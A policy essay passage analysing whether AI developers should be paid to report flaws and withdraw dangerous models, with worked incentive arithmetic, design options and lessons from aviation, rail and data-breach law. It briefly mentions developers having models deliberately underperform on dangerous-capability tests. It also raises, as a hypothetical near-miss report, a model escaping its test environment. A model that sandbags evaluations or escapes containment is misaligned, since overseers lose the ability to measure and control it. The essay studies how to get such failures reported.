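AI developers are few and rich, which weakens the case for compensating them more than anything else on the list does. Compensation was most useful on farms because no fine that a farmer could afford would have outweighed a quick sale. A large developer with several products can afford a fine of 133 on a model worth 100. The case for compensation is stronger for a start-up whose only asset is one model, because it is in much the same position as the farmer.

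The harm from a flawed model may be far greater than the model's value. This strengthens the case for paying a developer that would otherwise take no precautions and hide its failures, as in the worked example. Suppose an unreported failure does harm of 10,000 and failures happen 45 per cent of the time without precautions, so the expected harm is 4,500. Paying 70 for each failure costs 31.5 on average, which is worthwhile if the reports prevent even 1 per cent of the expected harm.

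However, a high payment can increase harm if a heavy fine already makes the developer careful. Suppose that precautions have cut failures to 25 per cent, so that the expected harm is 2,500 even if the developer hides them all. With a payment above 50, the developer would report failures but stop taking precautions, and the expected harm would be 4,500, minus whatever the reports prevent. The payment therefore helps only if reports arrive early enough to prevent more than 44 per cent of the 4,500. They might if attackers have not yet found the flaw, but probably not if someone has already used it to steal the weights.

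Finally, developers hold most of the evidence of failure, which strengthens the case for some kind of incentive. The Institute for Progress notes that much of the crucial information about automated AI research stays inside the companies. It also states, more firmly than Arnold and Llerena, that neither California's law nor New York's would have required OpenAI to disclose the Hugging Face breach. Developers also decide how hard to look for flaws, and one that expects to lose its best product over a bad result has a reason to skip a test, as the cattle farmer does in the New Zealand model.

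### Possible designs

If compensation were a flat share of the documented cost of training, officials could use the developer's invoices for computing time instead of guessing what the model might have earned. But the developer could inflate that cost by charging failed experiments, salaries and shared computers to the model, or by agreeing on a high price with a cloud company that owns part of the developer.

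Unpopular models are a bigger problem. Suppose two models each cost 100 to train, and one has 20 left to earn while the other has 500. If compensation is 60 per cent of training cost, the developer of the first would gain 40 by withdrawing it, and the developer of the second would lose 440. Developers would therefore mostly use the scheme to withdraw models that were failing anyway. They could easily find a flaw to report, if Anthropic is right that nobody can yet block every bypass. Payment would therefore have to depend on an independent finding that the flaw was dangerous, not just that it existed. Capping the payment at the model's remaining value, as American law does for banned pesticides, would remove the gain on unpopular models, but officials would then have to estimate that value after all.

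A payment that falls with each day between discovery and report gives the developer a reason to report sooner. Suppose the model earns 90 over 300 days, and the payment starts at 90 and falls by 1 a day. Each day of waiting then earns the developer 0.3 but reduces the payment by 1. But if the penalty equals the payment on offer at the time, a developer that has not reported within the first 27 days does better to stay silent for good, because the payment has fallen below what hiding is worth. The starting payment is also well above the ceiling for prevention.

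The larger difficulty is establishing the date of discovery, which English farmers falsified in the 1740s. A developer could choose the date without lying, because its engineers could log the flaw as an ordinary bug and recognise it as dangerous on a convenient day. The date would have to come from a record that the developer doesn't control, such as a test result sent automatically to an outside auditor. This would discourage the developer from running tests unless they were compulsory.

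It would help if the developer's reporting time were counted only until it sent a short notice. In *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, Wei and Heim (2026) suggest that companies might report severe incidents soon after discovering them and add details once they have investigated.

The worked example already assumes that developers that concealed a flaw get no compensation. Without that rule, a developer caught concealing a flaw would still be compensated, which would cancel out the penalty, and the payment needed to get a developer to report would rise from 69 to 90. To apply the rule, officials must prove what the developer knew, and people in the company can make that harder by not writing things down.

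Compensation achieves more if the government pays only developers that passed an audit of their precautions before release. Careless developers then gain nothing by reporting, so they hide their failures. At a payment of 70, a careless developer still makes more on average than a careful one (86 against 82.5), because hiding a flawed model is so profitable. Once the payment exceeds about 79, the careful developer makes more and also reports failures. This is the only design here in which a penalty no larger than the payment is enough to get developers both to take precautions and to report failures.

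It depends on the audit, though, and developers could influence the audit. In *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals for American regulation, the forecasting group AI Futures Project warns that companies might make their models deliberately underperform in tests of dangerous abilities, and would press assessors to find their systems safe. The group expects auditors to be able to detect the underperformance, partly by training the models further on the tested tasks, but thinks it would be hard to build an institution that can withstand the pressure.

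An industry fund would spare taxpayers the cost. A levy shared among 1,000 farms hardly affects what each farmer gets for reporting, but there are too few leading AI developers for the same to be true of them. If a fund had five equal members, each developer would pay a fifth of its own compensation, and the payment needed to get a report would rise from 69 to about 82.

The other members have mixed motives too. Each would pay about 16 towards the compensation but could win many of the withdrawn model's customers, which gives it a reason to call any flaw dangerous. A member that suspects the same flaw in its own model has a reason to play it down. The fund would therefore need an evaluator that no member had chosen.

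Credits for customers would go to people who cannot prevent the flaw. They would also reduce the anger a developer faces when it switches a model off. In the worked example, every 10 of goodwill that the credits save lowers the payment needed for a report by about 8. It also lowers the ceiling for prevention by 10, because the developer loses less by failing.

Publicly funded credits could also weaken a developer's incentive to prevent failures. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) analyzes a developer that sells model access to businesses, which build their own products on the model. These businesses bear safety-related costs, so they will pay more for a safer model. If the public covered part of those costs, the businesses would pay less for safety. If the developer funded the credits itself, it would keep its reason to be careful but lose more by reporting a failure.

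Customers could exploit such a scheme by increasing their usage as soon as they heard rumours of a withdrawal, so the credit should be based on their average bill over earlier months. Everyone would know when access ended, but officials would have to confirm that the developer withdrew the model for safety reasons before the public paid for it, because developers retire old models all the time.

### The case against paying

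Even a well-designed payment would send the most public money to the riskiest developers. At 70 per reported failure, a developer that fails 25 per cent of the time would receive 17.5 on average, and one that fails 45 per cent of the time would receive 31.5. Either could use the money to train a successor with the same flaw.

Compensation payments would be large relative to the budgets of the agencies involved. The Institute for Progress wants Congress to give the Commerce Department's testing centre, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, at least $84 million a year. Anthropic's fixed computing bill is more than that per day, according to second-hand figures in Common Dreams. An agency that had to compensate developers from such a budget would have the same reason to delay a withdrawal as the EPA had under the old pesticide indemnity.

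Politicians have lately discussed having AI companies pay the public. WTOP News' *Anthropic pledges $200 million to research AI’s economic impact* (2026) reports that in June 2026 President Trump said he would ask leading AI companies about "giving back" to the public, and that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had met Senator Bernie Sanders to discuss a public stake in such companies. Amodei suggested that taxes on "relevant companies" could help to fund a basic income. The AI Now Institute's *Reject the Bailout for AI Firms* urges the federal government to make clear that it will not tolerate a bailout of the industry. Voters might not see much difference between a bailout and compensation for withdrawing a product on safety grounds, although the two are not the same.

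Supporters of payment could reply that fairness doesn't depend on wealth. Suppose a developer trained a model lawfully, passed every required test and then reported a danger that nobody had foreseen. An order to delete the weights would impose a large loss on the developer for everyone else's benefit. This is a reasonable argument for compensating developers for deletion, which has been rare. The argument is much weaker for a suspension, because the developer still has its model afterward.

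### What people have actually proposed

No one seems to have published a proposal to pay developers for withdrawing a dangerous model already on sale. The closest proposals concern "pacing", which means deliberately limiting the speed of AI development. In July 2026, over 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter asking the US government to support work on tools for pacing.

The Institute for Progress proposes first setting thresholds for dangerous kinds of AI research carried out by AI systems. If a company crossed one, the government would encourage it to move staff and computers to safety research or to serving customers. The institute does not argue that this is justified yet for any company.

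Three of the report's suggestions come close to compensation. It suggests plans for such a shift that preserve the companies' commercial viability, policies that do not systematically disadvantage more cautious companies, and a testing centre that can sign contracts with developers to support safety work, for example by subsidising computing time for teams working on alignment. But the subsidy would pay for research, not replace income from a withdrawn product. The report also gives no rate or formula for what a company that slowed down might receive.

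Under AI Futures Project's proposals, developers would keep earning money from customers, so the government would have less reason to compensate them. The simplest option is a temporary pause in which companies must use all their computers to serve outside customers with existing models. A milder version would reserve perhaps 70 per cent of computing for customers and 25 per cent for safety research whose results the company publishes. The group mentions subsidies only in a list of possible mechanisms.

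Its most ambitious option would cap the risk that each company may create, as estimated by independent assessors. This could reward withdrawal without any payment. If a company may create one unit of risk a month and its current model accounts for 0.8, withdrawing the model would free most of the allowance for something else. But the company would gain even more by persuading the assessors that the model's risk was only 0.2, so it would still have a reason to keep bad results from them.

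These schemes would do little about a flaw in the model that earns the money. If that model is dangerous, serving more customers with it increases the danger, and the developer loses the income that was supposed to reduce its losses from pausing.

Coordinated pauses address a different part of the loss. In Marketplace's *You realized the AI you’re creating may be dangerous. Now what?*, the researcher Schuett argues that when one developer finds dangerous abilities in a model, others should probably stop too, because their models may be very similar. If everyone stops, no one loses customers to a rival, so reporting becomes less costly without public money. But rivals would have good reason to press a company not to report a failure that would make them all pause. Schuett does not favour a purely voluntary arrangement and would eventually want government enforcement. *Coordinated Pausing*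 cites a survey of 51 experts, though not of the companies' shareholders, in which 93 per cent agreed that developers should pause if they find sufficiently dangerous capabilities.

Most other proposals rely on orders and penalties. According to Mandiner's *Kikapcsolási jogot adnának az amerikai kormánynak a mesterséges intelligencia fölött* (2026), a bill from Representative Ted Lieu would make AI companies report incidents and faults to the government and prepare responses ranging from an initial slowdown to a complete stop. Anthropic's June 2026 framework, described by Quartz (2026), would tie civil penalties to a developer's global revenue and raise them for repeated violations. Linking fines to revenue makes it easier to reach the sums the worked example calls for. Raising them for repeated violations is less helpful, because a developer with one very dangerous flaw to hide would face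 the lowest rate.

### What other industries did instead of paying

Wei and Heim compared incident reporting in nine safety-critical industries, including aviation, nuclear power, rail and medicine. They describe penalties for failing to report and limited liability for people who do report as common legal incentives, but they don't include payment among them.

Researchers have found that the same system rarely works well both for punishing companies and for learning from their mistakes. A company that fears a fine is unlikely to volunteer its mistakes. Aviation separates the two jobs. NASA, which does not regulate airlines, runs the Aviation Safety Reporting System and removes names from the reports. With some exceptions, the regulator can't use the reports for enforcement. The system has received over two million reports since 1975.

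American railways copied the idea, with a system also run by NASA, but only 23 of about 800 companies joined. Some later left because they thought it was ineffective. Immunity is evidently not enough to make companies take part if they see no benefit in it. Wei and Heim doubt that AI developers would be as willing as airlines to take part, because they compete fiercely and have been reluctant to share technical details. Aviation's other voluntary schemes also work in partnership with trade unions, which hardly exist in the AI industry.

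Even the aviation success is limited evidence for withdrawals, because a pilot who reports a near miss doesn't expect the airline to lose its best aircraft. Immunity removes the punishment for reporting, but it doesn't replace the income a developer gives up by withdrawing a product. In the worked example, if a report also exposed the developer to penalties of 20 for breaking safety rules, the payment needed would rise from 69 to about 85, and immunity could only bring it back to 69.

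*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes a form of immunity for AI companies that find violations through systematic audits. Companies that disclose a violation promptly and correct it could receive reduced penalties or none, except in certain serious or bad-faith cases. Tying immunity to regular audits also gives companies less excuse for not having looked for violations. But the exception for serious cases is hard to set, because regulators most want companies to report serious flaws.

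Lawsuits also deter companies from reporting failures. In *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*, McGregor (2026) says companies have contributed little to the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harm from AI that he founded, because an honest account of what went wrong would help an injured person's lawyer, and a court may force the company to hand it over. He points to a trial in March 2026 in which a jury found Meta and Google liable for harm from addictive social media, with about 2,000 similar cases pending. He advises companies to have their own lawyers turn incidents into engineering requirements without adding to the companies' liability.

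Legal protection seems to matter to people who might report failures. In a survey of healthcare providers that Wei and Heim cite, 72 per cent of physicians said they would be more likely to report incidents if courts could not obtain the reports. Again, these are stated intentions, and they come from individuals rather than companies. The protection also hurts victims, who lose evidence, as they do under the CPSC's Fast Track programme. A narrower rule could keep the report out of court but leave the underlying test results available. Companies would then be freer to report, though they would still have a reason not to run the tests.

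Some developers want broader protection from liability. OpenAI backed a bill in Illinois that Anthropic opposed, and Anthropic called for legislation that was not a "get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability", according to Fortune (2026). Protection from liability works like compensation, except that injured people pay for it instead of taxpayers. If developers get it without having to report failures, it doesn't encourage them to report failures or prevent them.

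Keeping full liability would preserve the incentive to prevent harm, but it works poorly for the largest risks. Suppose a flaw has a 1 per cent chance of causing harm of 10,000, and the developer's total assets are 1,000. The expected harm is 100, more than the 90 the model can still earn, so the developer ought to withdraw the model. But the developer can't lose more than its 1,000, so it expects to pay only 10 and keeps the model on sale. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds that companies have less reason to invest in safety when harm is diffuse, delayed or hard to trace.

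Researchers have measured some effects of compulsory reporting. Kesari (2023), cited by Wei and Heim, found that complaints of identity theft fell by 10.1 per cent on average where companies had to report data breaches to state attorneys general. Some states exempted breaches of encrypted data, and companies there did not report cases in which thieves had also taken the encryption key. In states that closed this loophole, consumer complaints about breaches fell by 13.1 per cent. The wording of a duty to report can evidently affect behaviour a good deal. Carmakers have also exploited vague wording. When American rules were unclear about which documents on defects they had to hand over, manufacturers denied that defects existed or affected safety, and one later recalled vehicles for the problems it had disputed.

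Voluntary reports can cover events that compulsory ones leave out, particularly near misses, which are less damaging for a company to admit. In one hospital study cited by Wei and Heim, fewer than 1 per cent of reported incidents caused major harm and 82 per cent caused none. A developer might well report that a model had briefly escaped its test environment if nobody would order the model's withdrawal as a result. Such reports could reveal a dangerous pattern before the developer had a valuable product to protect. McGregor suggests that governments start with security incidents, because companies and officials already have routines for sharing information about them.

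Governments can also make it riskier for a developer to hide a failure by ensuring that some people inside the company are free to disclose it. AI Futures Project suggests giving outside auditors the same access as employees, and the Institute for Progress supports a federal bill to strengthen protection for whistleblowers. In the worked example, if the chance of exposure rises from 30 to 60 per cent, the fine needed to make the developer report without compensation falls from 300 to 150. Without compensation, the developer would also have good reason to take precautions, because it would lose the model's full value in a failure.
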